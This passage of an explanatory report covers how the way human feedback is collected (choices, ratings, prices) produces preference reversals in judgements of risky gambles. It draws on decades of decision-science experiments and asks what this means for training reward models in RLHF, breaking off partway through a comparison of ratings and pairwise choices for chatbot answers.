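# How the way of asking shapes human feedback about risky outcomes

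## What does a rater judge when outcomes are uncertain?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. Developers show a person, the rater, two answers to the same question, or two clips of a robot at work, and ask which is better. They use many such judgements to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any output a numerical score. Then they train the original system to produce outputs that score well. Many papers call the rater an "annotator" or "labeler".

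Raters often judge outputs whose consequences are uncertain. For example, a chatbot might recommend a treatment that usually works, or a delivery robot might squeeze between two pedestrians and happen to touch neither. How good such an output is depends partly on how one feels about risk, and psychologists and economists have known for decades that the attitude to risk people report can change with how they are asked. A reward model may therefore learn different attitudes to risk from different kinds of questions.

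### A safe bet and a long shot

A gamble is an option with several possible outcomes, each with its own probability (economists usually say "lottery"). In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, the economists Shubatt and Yang (2024) showed online participants a pair of gambles and paid some of them real money based on their answers. One gamble, which this report calls the safe bet, pays $4.75 with a 94% chance and otherwise nothing. The other, the long-shot bet, pays $21.25 with a 21% chance and otherwise nothing.

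The expected value of a gamble is its average payout over very many plays. For a gamble with a single prize, that is the prize times its probability, which gives $4.465 for the safe bet and $4.4625 for the long-shot bet. The difference is a quarter of a cent, so someone who cared only about the average payout would have almost no reason to prefer either bet.

Most people care about more than a gamble's average payoff, and expected utility is the standard way to model this. A utility function u assigns each amount of money a number for how much it matters to the person, and the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of those numbers. If the second ten dollars matter less to someone than the first ten, u flattens out as the amounts grow, and big unlikely prizes lose some of their appeal. Kim, Seligman and Kable (2012), in *Preference Reversals in Decision Making Under Risk*,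 used one of the simplest versions, in which a chance p of winning an amount a is worth p × a^α. A person is risk-neutral and goes by expected value alone when α equals 1, risk-averse when α is below 1, and risk-seeking when α is above 1.

Shubatt and Yang fitted the same kind of curve to a large collection of choices between gambles and got an α of 0.85, which is mild risk aversion. On this curve, the safe bet has a higher expected utility (0.94 × 4.75^0.85, or 3.53) than the long-shot bet (0.21 × 21.25^0.85, or 2.82).

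Those numbers have no familiar unit, so it helps to convert them back into money. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that a person finds as good as the gamble. For the safe bet, it is the c that solves c^0.85 = 3.53, or about $4.42. For the long-shot bet, it is about $3.39.

| | Safe bet | Long-shot bet |
|---|---|---|
| Prize and chance | $4.75 at 94% | $21.25 at 21% |
| Expected value | $4.465 | $4.4625 |
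| Expected utility (α = 0.85) | 3.53 | 2.82 |
| Certainty equivalent (α = 0.85) | $4.42 | $3.39 |

A person's risk attitude is how much their valuation of a gamble differs from its expected value because the outcome is uncertain. Here the difference is 5 cents for the safe bet and $1.07 for the long-shot bet.

The 0.85 should be treated with caution. The fitted curve accounts for a bit over half of the variation in how often people chose each gamble, so it is a rough average over many people and problems. In some rival theories, people distort the probabilities as well as the amounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats expected utility as an account of how people should choose, and notes that classical economics often uses it to describe how they do choose. For reward models, the descriptive reading matters first, since developers fit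 them to the answers raters actually give.

### From comparisons to a score

The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of preference data. Someone asked two language models who the South African president is. One answered "Jacob Zuma". The other named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking a recent source. A rater preferred the second answer. The training data includes only the question, the two answers and the rater's choice. The preferred answer was both correct and more cautious, so the data doesn't show which quality led the rater to choose it.

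To get from wins to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives outputs A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), then the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' actual preferences as probable as possible.

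Suppose 75 raters in 100 choose the safe bet over the long-shot bet. The formula fits this result if the safe bet's score is higher by the natural logarithm of 75/25, about 1.10. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit, and so do 101.10 and 100, because the formula contains only the difference. As Liu and colleagues put it in statistical terms, pairwise data identify only differences in reward.

A difference in Bradley-Terry scores reflects how reliably raters pick the winner, not necessarily how much the difference between the answers matters. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two improvements to a chatbot's answers, one that corrects an obvious spelling mistake and one that replaces dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Nearly every rater would prefer the improved answer in both cases, so Bradley-Terry assigns both improvements about the same gap in score. Real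 datasets make the gap even harder to interpret, because they typically contain only one comparison for each pair of answers, and one vote is not enough to estimate a frequency.

In the last step, developers train the policy, the system's rule for producing outputs. The policy is a probability distribution over responses, so the same prompt can lead to many different ones. Training raises the average score of these responses, minus a penalty for moving too far from the system's earlier behaviour. Developers include the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that moves far from that behaviour tends to produce responses that the reward model mistakenly scores too highly.

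Averaging scores weighted by probability is the same arithmetic as expected utility, with the score in place of u. If a reward model scored money linearly, a policy choosing between the two bets would be almost indifferent. If the scores followed the 0.85 curve, it would take the safe bet. Both cases assume that the model scores outcomes ($4.75, $21.25 or nothing). A reward model can also score the offer of a gamble before anyone knows the result, and then the score already reflects the rater's risk attitude. Which of these the model scores depends on what the rater saw.

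### What the rater gets to see

Sometimes the response being rated states the odds. For example, a chatbot might say that a plan is 90% likely to work, or that an operation helps nine patients in ten and leaves one worse off. Of the situations raters face, this is the one that experiments on gambles match most closely, and a few of those experiments resemble the rater's job. In the online study *Trust me; I know what I am doing*, participants made health and investment decisions for other people. They chose between two risky options of similar expected value and also put a value on each option separately. Raters of medical or financial advice are in a similar position because they judge risks that someone else will take.

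A rater can judge a gamble as a whole if the answer states the odds correctly, but ordinary chatbot answers often leave them out. An answer that simply recommends an operation hides the gamble, and the rater may well prefer it for that reason. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

Other raters see only what happened, not the odds. In robotics and simulated control tasks, they typically compare two trajectory segments, which are short stretches of recorded behaviour. In the standard set-up that *RENEW* (2026) describes, the rater marks the first as better, the second as better, or the two as equal. If a robot's shortcut through a crowd hits somebody 2% of the time, about 98 of 100 clips will show a quick, clean pass, and a rater who watches one of those has good reason to approve. People often judge financial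 advice the same way, for example when a friend's advice to put everything into one share seems brilliant because the share doubled.

The running pair of bets shows that a single outcome can be a poor guide to the gamble behind it. Suppose a risk-neutral rater watches one play of each bet and prefers whichever paid more. The long-shot bet wins the comparison whenever it pays, which is 21% of the time. The safe bet wins when it pays and the long-shot bet doesn't, which is 0.94 × 0.79, or about 74% of the time. In the remaining 5% or so, neither pays. Someone who recorded these answers as votes on the bets themselves would conclude that the rater strongly favours the safe bet, although the rater values the two almost identically and was only judging which outcome was better.

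A sample of many outcomes falls between these cases. A saver looking through a fund's monthly returns for the past ten years sees no stated probabilities but gets a fair sense of them from the record. Tung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes*, applied this idea to a robot moving among pedestrians. They point out that the usual preference question shows one fixed path, while a real robot's action leads to a spread of outcomes because people react differently each time. So they simulated 50 runs for each action, such as slowing down or turning left. They measured how close the robot came to anyone, how far pedestrians had to deviate, how much progress the robot made, how smooth its path was and how many collisions occurred.

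The raters in that study were synthetic: formulas that compared the actions by their 50 runs. It is still unknown how well a human rater would take in 50 clips. Fifty runs can also be too few. If an accident happens in 2% of runs, a sample of 50 has about a 36% chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of containing none. The same sample size would represent the long-shot bet rather well, with ten or eleven wins on average.

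### Choosing, ranking, rating, pricing

The form of the answer varies too. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, describe formats that developers of language models have used. Raters may choose between two responses, rank a whole group, or score each response from 1 to 5 and then rank them. Economists would add a fourth format, the price. Kim and colleagues asked people for the smallest sum they would accept in place of playing a gamble, which for an honest and clear-headed person is the certainty equivalent. Whitfill and Slocum used prices to evaluate chatbot answers, gathering more than 25,000 judgements in which raters said how much they would hypothetically pay to replace one response with another.

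Each such way of asking is an elicitation procedure, or format for short. The format also affects how the reward model learns. In the baseline set-up of *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), the network learns to predict ratings by minimizing squared error. A comparison doesn't provide a number to predict, so training uses choice probabilities instead. Comparisons dominate in practice. Most of the methods covered in the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) accept only pairwise preferences. Developers who have rankings or scores often convert them into winner-loser pairs and discard the size of the difference.

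That conversion assumes procedure invariance, which means that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same order of preference. A rater who gave one answer a 4 and another a 3, for example, would also pick the first in a direct choice. The formats can produce different numbers, but they must never rank the options in opposite orders. Somebody whose certainty equivalents are $4.42 for the safe bet and $3.39 for the long-shot bet should choose the safe bet, rank it first, rate it no lower than the long-shot bet and demand more money to part with it. If people behave this way, a developer can pick whichever format is cheapest and mix data from several.

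When offered a safe bet and a long-shot bet, many people choose the safe one but put a higher price on the long shot. Lambert and colleagues raise a related doubt about AI feedback, that results may shift merely because raters can pick from more than two options. Neither point alone shows that a given reward model has gone wrong, but a developer who never asks raters about risky outcomes might not notice if it had.

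For anyone who trains models on judgements of uncertain outcomes, though, it leaves three questions. What does a reward model learn when the answers depend on how the question was asked? Which formats give consistent answers when the wording, the scale or the day changes? And can anyone use the answers to separate a rater's attitude to risk from the rater's other values and the effects of how the question was asked?

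## Why do people choose one gamble and put a higher price on the other?

Earlier work by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had suggested that people attend mostly to the odds when they choose between gambles, and mostly to the sums of money when they price one. They reasoned that they could therefore design two gambles so that people would choose one but ask more money for the other. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) reports three experiments that tested this idea, and the reversal appeared in all three.

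### The classic experiment

In the first experiment, 173 male students looked at pairs of hypothetical bets with equal or similar expected values. One pair set a 99% chance of winning $4 (and a 1% chance of losing $1) against a 33% chance of winning $16 (and a 67% chance of losing $2). The students said which bet they would rather play and how strongly they preferred it. About an hour later, they saw the bets again, one at a time. This time they were asked to imagine owning a ticket to play each bet and to name the lowest price at which they would sell it.

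The students chose the safe bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they then put the higher price on the long shot. Choosing one option while valuing the other more highly is called a preference reversal, and Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted reversals in this direction. When students chose the long shot, they then put the higher price on the safe bet only 6% of the time. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern, because students reported preferences just as strong in the pairs they reversed as in the pairs where their answers agreed.

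In the second experiment, students named the highest price they would pay for a bet. Buyers name lower prices than sellers, and the difference was largest for the long shots. Sellers had asked $3.56 more than the expected value for an average long shot, while buyers offered slightly less than the expected value. Predicted reversals fell to about half of the cases in which students chose the safe bet, and opposite reversals became more common.

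The third experiment had only 14 students and used a roulette wheel and real payments. Each student made every choice and set every selling price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to think again. When students chose the safe bet, they still put a higher price on the other one more than half the time.

In an interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student chose a bet with a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over a bet with an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points all three times. Each bet carried a small possible loss, and their expected values were 386 and 385 points. Yet he priced the safer bet at 400 points each time, the most he could win from it, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550.

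A student with these preferences can lose points without playing a bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for 550 points, lets him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buys the safe bet back for 400. The student then has neither bet and has lost 150 points. Lichtenstein and Slovic used this "money pump" in interviews with 11 of the 14 students. Six changed some of their answers after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing about the pump, and two insisted that their original answers were how they felt.

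In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment outside the laboratory with patrons of a Las Vegas casino and found the same reversals, even for bets with negative expected values.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists had been careless with incentives. In 1979 they ran the experiment with stricter controls, giving one group a real financial stake and the other none. They expected the effect to disappear or at least shrink a lot (Loomes and Pogrebna, 2017, *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*), but it persisted and did not shrink much.

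| Experiment | Price asked for | Real stakes | Predicted reversals, as a share of safe-bet choices | Opposite reversals, as a share of long-shot choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, first | Selling | No | 83% | 6% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, second | Buying | No | 51% | 27% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, third | Selling | Yes | 56% | 11% |
| Grether and Plott, no incentives | Selling | No | 56% | 10% |
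| Grether and Plott, incentives | Selling | Yes | 70% | 13% |

Monetary incentives didn't remove preference reversals, but they probably didn't make them worse either. Many people took the last two rows to mean that they did. Braga doubts this in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, because the usual measure depends on how many people chose the safe bet, and in Grether and Plott's data fewer people chose it when money was at stake. As a share of all the pairs, predicted reversals were 27% without incentives and 25% with them.

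### Did the payment scheme distort the prices?

Getting honest prices is harder than getting honest choices, because a seller who expects to haggle will ask for too much. The standard remedy, which Becker, DeGroot and Marschak proposed in 1964, is to remove the haggling. The participant names a price for the bet, and then a random device produces an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the participant sells the bet for that offer. Otherwise the participant plays the bet.

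Under this scheme, people who maximize expected utility do best by stating their true price. Suppose someone considers raising their price from $4.00 to $4.01. This matters only if the offer is exactly $4.00, when they would keep the bet instead of taking the money. They should therefore raise the price if the bet is worth more than $4.00 to them and leave it alone otherwise. Repeating this argument cent by cent leads to the certainty equivalent.

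The argument for naming one's certainty equivalent treats each possible offer separately. This works under expected utility, which adds up the contributions of different events, but Karni and Safra pointed out in 1987 that it may fail for people who follow some other rule. If people distort probabilities, for example, changing what happens at one offer can change the weight they put on the other outcomes, so the best price to name need not be the certainty equivalent. Holt had raised a related worry in 1986 about the common practice of paying for one task drawn at random. This turns the whole session into one big gamble, and someone who violates expected utility might not answer each task as they would on its own. In either case, people could choose one gamble and put a higher price on the other without having inconsistent preferences.

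These were good objections to the experiments that used such schemes, but they can't be the main explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the highest reversal rate when they asked about imaginary bets, with no payment scheme to distort the answers. Braga notes that later experiments also contradicted both explanations. In one, published in 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had participants play the bet they had chosen from a pair half the time, and the bet they had priced higher the other half. Only the order of the prices, not their size, affected which bet they played, and people still reversed.

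### Circular choices or bad prices?

Another possibility is that the prices are accurate and the preferences are circular. Someone might prefer the long shot to $4.50, $4.50 to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. This person would price the long shot above $4.50 and the safe bet below $4.50, but choose the safe bet over the long shot.

Regret theory, which Loomes and Sugden developed in the 1980s, allows for such circular preferences. In this theory, people compare what they got with what they would have got from the other option, and give disproportionate weight to large differences. Someone choosing between a sure $4.50 and the long shot would most regret missing the big prize. If the choice is between $4.50 and the safe bet, they would most regret ending up with nothing for the sake of an extra quarter.

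Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman found a way to tell circular preferences from bad prices. They also had people choose between each bet and a preset sum of money, and looked at cases where the sum fell between the two prices. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet from this report's example pair ($4.75 at 94%, against $21.25 at 21%) but prices it at $4 and the long shot at $7. That person then chooses between $4.50 and each bet.

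| What the person picks when offered $4.50 | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The long shot over $4.50, but $4.50 over the safe bet | The choices go in a circle |
| $4.50 over both bets | The price of the long shot was too high |
| Both bets over $4.50 | The price of the safe bet was too low |
| $4.50 over the long shot, but the safe bet over $4.50 | Both prices were off |

Overpricing of the long shot turned out to be the main cause. Circular choices accounted for perhaps 5% to 10% of the effect.

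Loomes and Pogrebna had two reservations about this design. A single preset sum can miss the narrow range in which a particular person's choices go in a circle. And if only the order of the prices affects the payment, people have no reason to get the amounts right, so it is risky to conclude that a price is too high. Loomes and Pogrebna also wanted to allow for people often answering the same question differently when asked it again.

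So Loomes and Pogrebna asked the same questions many times. In their larger experiment, 184 people considered a safer bet paying £12 with an 80% chance and a long shot paying £50 with a 25% chance. Participants chose between each bet and various sure sums, facing each choice four times with other questions in between. From these answers, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the sum at which a person would pick the bet half the time. Participants also chose directly between the two bets eight times, and valued each bet four times by moving a slider under the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak scheme.

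If circular choices caused the reversals, the reversals should also have appeared when values were estimated from people's choices. But only 13 people had estimated values that conflicted with their direct choices, 12 of them in the predicted direction. When people set values with a slider, 117 reversed in the predicted direction and one reversed in the opposite direction.

| | Safe bet (£12 at 80%) | Long shot (£50 at 25%) |
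|---|---|---|
| Expected value | £9.60 | £12.50 |
| Average value estimated from repeated choices | £8.18 | £6.55 |
| Average value named directly | £8.87 | £18.32 |

Nearly half of the participants valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, yet chose the safe bet all eight times. Regret theory can't account for that. The 12-to-1 split suggests that a few people's choices are cyclical, but that overpricing accounts for far more of the mismatch between choices and prices.

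Loomes and Pogrebna use "overpricing" as shorthand for pricing a gamble higher than people's choices imply. They take no position on whether the prices or the choices show what people truly prefer.

### Can random mistakes explain it?

Lichtenstein and Slovic had already tested the simplest version of this idea. Suppose that a fraction p of answers come from people who truly prefer the safe bet, that the same preference lies behind choices and prices, and that people make random mistakes at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which the safe bet wins both ways and d the share in which the long shot wins both ways. Let b be the share of predicted reversals and c the share of opposite ones. Then, whatever the two error rates are,

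p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side can't exceed 0.25 for any probability, but the right side was about 0.295 in the first experiment and above 0.25 in the other two. The model comes closest at p = 0.5, where the two kinds of reversal should be equally common. In the first experiment, they made up 42.5% and 3.1% of all cases.

That test assumes that a pricing mistake is equally likely whichever bet a person prefers, and Braga shows why it might not be. A very confused person might name any price between zero and the bet's prize with equal probability. A long shot has a much bigger prize, so its random price can go much higher. For the running pair, the long shot would get the higher of two such prices with probability 1 − 4.75/(2 × 21.25), or about 89%, so random error alone can produce a lopsided pattern.

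Braga also developed a more general model in which people draw a new set of preferences for each decision. It can fit the lopsided reversals, but only by assuming distributions of preferences that are hard to justify.

Blavatskyy proposed a stricter version in 2009, in which a person's price for a bet varies from one occasion to the next in a way that matches their choices. For example, the chance that they price the bet below $5 equals the chance that they pick $5 over the bet. A few very high prices can pull up the average for a long shot, so someone who usually picks the safe bet might still price the long shot higher on average.

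But a few very high prices don't move the median much. In Blavatskyy's model, the median price is the sum at which the person picks the bet half the time, so median prices must agree with the majority of choices. Loomes and Pogrebna compared each person's median valuations with their majority choices and found 117 reversals, which the model rules out. People do make random mistakes, but mistakes around a correct price aren't enough to explain these reversals, and something also pushes the typical price of a long shot upwards.

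### The pull of the prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic's own explanation was that people price a bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, but not far enough. A 94% chance of $4.75 needs only a small adjustment, while a 21% chance of $21.25 needs a large one, so it ends up overpriced. People choosing between the two bets don't need such a starting point, because they can compare odds with odds and prizes with prizes.

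Their second experiment supports this. Across its 49 pairs, the more the long shot's prize exceeded the safe bet's prize, the more often people put a higher price on the long shot (a correlation of 0.55). This gap had almost no relation to which bet people chose (−0.03). Possible losses were strongly related to choices but had no effect on prices. This pattern would be odd if people used a single calculation of value both to choose bets and to price them.

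Some participants described the process themselves. One student defended his price for a long shot by saying it was less than half the prize. When the experimenter mentioned that his chance of winning was only 7 in 36, the student said he had thought about the odds when choosing but not when pricing, which had given him "two different perspectives on the problem".

Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman generalized the idea into a principle usually called scale compatibility. People give a feature of an option more weight when it is in the same units as the answer they have to give. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so people give prizes extra weight when they set a price. The same principle explains why people also overprice large payments far in the future, even when no risk is involved.

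Eye-tracking provides more direct evidence about attention. Kim and colleagues found that people looked more at the probabilities when choosing and more at the amounts when pricing. To test whether the money unit causes this shift, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compared people who valued gambles in money with people who evaluated them without a monetary frame. The first group looked relatively more at the prizes. These results make attention a plausible part of the mechanism, but they don't explain how looking longer at a prize leads to a particular price.

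People might also combine the same information by different rules depending on how they are asked. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) compared prices with ratings of how attractive a gamble was. Under certain conditions, people seemed to add a value for the probability and a value for the prize when rating, and to multiply the same two values when pricing. Suppose a safe bet has values of 0.9 for its probability and 0.3 for its prize, and a long shot has 0.35 and 0.8. Adding gives 1.20 for the safe bet and 1.15 for the long shot, so the safe bet gets the better rating. Multiplying gives 0.27 and 0.28, so the long shot gets the higher price. The order flips even though the values are the same both times. Mellers and colleagues also found their data inconsistent with contingent weighting theory, in which the weights on probability and prize change with the type of response but the rule for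 combining them stays fixed.

### Hard comparisons and the middle of the list

Shubatt and Yang offer a different explanation, which they developed further in the October 2026 version of their paper. They assume that a person has ordinary, stable preferences but finds some options hard to compare. This difficulty makes choices noisy without favouring either option, but it shifts prices in a predictable direction.

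#### What makes a comparison hard

A comparison is easy when one option is better in every respect, because nobody has to trade anything off. It is hard when each option has large advantages over the other. Shubatt and Yang measure this with a ratio. The numerator is the difference between the two options' expected utilities. For the denominator, line up each option's outcomes from worst to best, and average the gap in utility between the two options over all the percentiles:

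ratio = |EU(x) − EU(y)| / ∫₀¹ |u(x at percentile q) − u(y at percentile q)| dq.

The ratio is 1 when one option is at least as good as the other at every percentile, and near 0 when its large advantages and disadvantages almost cancel out.

We can calculate the ratio for each bet in the running pair by comparing it with a sure $4, using dollars as utility. In the worst 6% of cases, the safe bet pays nothing, so the gap is $4. In the other 94%, it pays $4.75, so the gap is $0.75. The average gap is 0.06 × 4 + 0.94 × 0.75, or $0.945. Dividing the difference in expected value, $0.465, by this average gives a ratio of 0.49. The long shot has almost the same difference in expected value, but its average gap is $6.78, so its ratio is only 0.07. It is therefore much harder to judge whether a 21% chance of $21.25 beats $4 than whether a 94% chance of $4.75 does.

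People could instead compare each bet with a one-in-six chance of $24, which has the same expected value as the sure $4 but resembles the long shot and not the safe bet.

| | Against $4 for sure | Against a 1/6 chance of $24 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 0.49 | 0.07 |
| Long-shot bet | 0.07 | 0.34 |

In the model, a person comparing two options gets a noisy internal signal about which is better, and the signal is more precise when the ratio is higher. They pick the better option more than half the time, however hard the comparison is. A risk-averse person will therefore usually pick the safe bet over the long shot.

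Shubatt and Yang tested the ratio on nearly 10,000 choice problems and more than a million decisions. When people faced the same pair of gambles twice, they changed their answer about 16% of the time for the easiest comparisons and almost 30% for the hardest. In a smaller set of problems, people also took longer over the hard comparisons and felt less sure of their answers. The relationship held after controlling for how close the two gambles were in estimated value, so having little reason to prefer either option doesn't fully explain why people waver.

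#### Why prices drift

Economists often measure a gamble's price with a price list, a table in which each row offers a choice between the gamble and a different sum of money. The row where the person switches from one to the other gives the price. People can easily order the sums, but they find it hard to decide where the gamble belongs among them.

Someone who has no idea which row of the list is right will see every row as equally likely, so their best guess is the middle. With better information, their guess moves towards the right row. Prices are therefore pulled more strongly towards the middle when the comparison is harder.

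In Shubatt and Yang's simulations, each list runs from zero to the gamble's own prize. The middle is about $10.63 for the long shot and $2.38 for the safe bet, while both have expected values near $4.46. The pull towards the middle therefore raises the long shot's price a lot and lowers the safe bet's price a little. A person can choose the safe bet but price the long shot higher without their preferences changing.

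The model also predicts that asking for probabilities instead of prices should undo the reversal. The probability equivalent of a gamble is the chance of winning a fixed prize that a person finds as good as the gamble. If the fixed prize is $24, a risk-neutral person would name about 18.6% for either bet. In this unit, the safe bet is the harder one to value. Its list runs from zero to 94%, so answers are pulled up towards the middle, 47%. The long shot's list stops at 21%, so answers are pulled weakly down towards 10.5%.

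MacCrimmon and Smith had suggested something similar in 1986: people unsure of a price have more room to overprice a long shot, and probability equivalents should reverse this. Butler and Loomes found some support for the idea in 2007. Shubatt and Yang added a formula for how hard each comparison is and predicted the same pattern for delayed payments.

#### Testing the prediction

The experiment had 151 participants, recruited online. It used three safe bets (with winning chances of 90%, 94% and 98%) and three long shots (19%, 21% and 23%). Each bet also had a version with prizes 1.6 times as large, making 12 bets in all. Every participant made 16 direct choices between bets and valued all 12 with price lists. A random half of the design used lists of sure sums, and the other half used lists of chances to win $24.

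Participants chose the safe bets well over half the time. Those who valued the bets in money gave higher average values to the long shots, while those who valued them in probabilities gave higher values to the safe bets, consistent with the choices. For the pair in the running example, the safe bet's median money value was $1.13 lower than the long shot's, but its median probability equivalent was 27 percentage points higher. Because the medians also reversed, these results count against Blavatskyy's model too.

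The evidence on money is weaker. The three comparisons involving the long shot with a 23% chance went in the predicted direction, but their medians weren't significantly different. Because each person used only one of the two units, the flip is a difference between groups, and the data don't show that a given individual would flip.

Shubatt and Yang also asked participants how uncertain they were about their valuations. Reported uncertainty was 56% higher for long shots than for safe bets when people valued them in money, and 16% lower when they valued them in chances. This matches the ratios in the table above. Among people who priced in money, those whose uncertainty was above the median reversed more often, by 15.6 percentage points, though this difference could plausibly be chance (p = 0.065).

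A parallel experiment with 152 people tested waiting instead of risk. Participants tended to choose a smaller payment soon over a larger one in about two years, but put a higher present value on the larger one. When they instead named a delay that would make a fixed payment equally good, the reversal disappeared. Regret theory does not cover waiting, and it predicts that reversals should survive the switch to probability equivalents. Salience theory, in which people give extra weight to whatever stands out, has the same two problems in its published form.

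Scale compatibility does better, since it also predicts a flip. If people answer in probabilities, they should give probabilities more weight, which favors the safe bet. A second experiment separates the two ideas more clearly.

#### Probability weighting that changes direction

People who price gambles tend to pay too much for small chances and too little for large ones, as if small probabilities were larger than they are and large ones smaller. Economists call this probability weighting. It is a central part of cumulative prospect theory, the best-known descriptive model of risky choice, in which people also judge outcomes against a reference point and react more strongly to losses than to gains.

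Shubatt and Yang argue that much of this pattern could come from the price list. A 10% chance of $27 has an expected value of $2.70, but a pull towards the middle of the list might lead a person to price it at, say, $4. That person then looks risk-seeking, as if they overweighted small chances. If the question is instead what chance of $27 would be as good as a sure $2.70, the same pull might raise the answer from 10% to, say, 20%. Someone who wants a 20% chance of $27 in return for $2.70 looks risk-averse, as if they underweighted small chances.

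This is what happened in an experiment that randomly assigned 302 people to answer in money or in probabilities. People who answered in money showed the usual pattern of being risk-seeking for small chances and risk-averse for large ones. Compared with them, people who answered in probabilities were more risk-averse at the low end and more risk-seeking at the high end. Probability-weighting curves fitted to the two sets of answers would bend in opposite directions. People also reported the most uncertainty away from the ends of the scale, where the model predicts that comparisons are hardest.

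Scale compatibility alone does not easily explain this pattern. If pricing in money only made prizes weigh more, it should raise values at both ends of the probability scale, whereas a pull towards the middle raises small values and lowers large ones.

However, Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment provides evidence against a pull towards the middle. The safe bet could pay at most £12, so such a pull should have lowered its price towards £6, but participants priced it slightly above the value estimated from their choices. They used a slider that started at zero, not a price list, so the model may not apply directly. Still, their prices look more as if they started from the prize and didn't adjust down far enough. Both effects could well be at work, with their relative strength depending on how the experimenter asks for the price.

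### Is there a stable preference underneath?

Slovic and others concluded from reversals that people often construct their preferences when asked. On this view, people don't already have a value in mind for a 21% chance of $21.25. They work out an answer using a method that the question brings to mind, so the method changes with the question. One student in the 1971 interviews described himself this way, explaining that he used "two different models" and saw no need to change either.

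Plott later defended a more optimistic idea, the discovered preference hypothesis. It holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are, so their first answers to an unfamiliar question are poorer evidence of those preferences than answers they give after experience. Braga mentions experiments in which the two kinds of reversal were about equally common after repetition and feedback, as one would expect if only random mistakes remained. Repetition without much feedback seems to do less. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants valued each bet four times, among scores of choices involving the same bets, and most of them still reversed.

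In Shubatt and Yang's account, people have a preference before they are asked, and their answers are noisy expressions of it. With a curved utility function and no probability weighting, their model explains 72% of the variation in how often people chose each gamble, compared with 59% for cumulative prospect theory. But a good fit to choices can't show that prices come from the same preference.

Loomes and Pogrebna's data provide a hard test of that claim. If choices and prices both expressed one preference, people whose choices favoured the long shot more strongly should also have priced it higher relative to the safe bet. But the correlation between the two across people was only 0.005. The prices weren't random, because people who gave one long shot a high price relative to other participants nearly always did the same for another, with a correlation of 0.915. So people are fairly consistent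 in how they choose and in how they price, but knowing how someone does one tells you very little about how they do the other.

I think this counts against the idea that noise around a single preference explains everything, at least for prices that people name directly.

 It leaves more room for it in price lists, where the pull to the middle has better support.

The three views have different implications for anyone who collects judgements about risk. If people construct their preferences, no format reveals the right answer, and choosing a format partly means choosing which preference to create. If people discover their preferences, raters need practice and feedback before their answers can be trusted. If preferences are stable but noisy, researchers could correct the answers afterwards with a good model of the noise. Shubatt and Yang don't recommend one format over the others, and they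 warn that even choice frequencies can mislead. People may value one gamble over the other by the same margin in two pairs, yet choose it far more reliably in the pair that is easier to compare.

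## Do ratings, comparisons and prices disagree when people judge AI outputs?

The feedback that people give to train AI systems changes with the question, as their judgments of gambles do. Researchers have found this by comparing ratings with direct choices, putting the same item to a rater twice, collecting prices and rewording the question. Almost none of this work varies risk, though. The raters mostly judged ordinary chatbot answers, or paths across a grid where the result of every move was certain. We can therefore learn something from these studies about how much the format matters in general, but very little about how it affects a rater's risk attitude.

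### Ratings against comparisons

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, started this line of work by collecting ratings and comparisons of the same chatbot answers. They had Alpaca-7B, a small language model, write five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. In one format, the rater scored a single answer from 1 to 7. In the other, which they call ranking, the rater saw two answers and either picked the better one or called them equal.

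To compare the formats, they turned each pair of ratings into a ranking, with equal scores counting as a tie. A pair is consistent if this ranking and the direct comparison have the same result (first answer, second answer or tie).

By this measure, the formats disagreed on 59.4% of the 500 pairs that people judged. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model that served as an AI rater, disagreed with itself on 58% of about 42,000 pairs. Adding up the cells of their results gives a milder picture:

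| Verdicts in the two formats | Human raters | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% | 14.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% | 27.7% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement comes from ties, which are unsurprising on a seven-point scale, especially since GPT-3.5-Turbo gave most answers a 5 or a 6. Opposite winners are the closest thing here to a preference reversal. When both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% of the time for the model. If the two formats were unrelated, the winners would differ about half the time.

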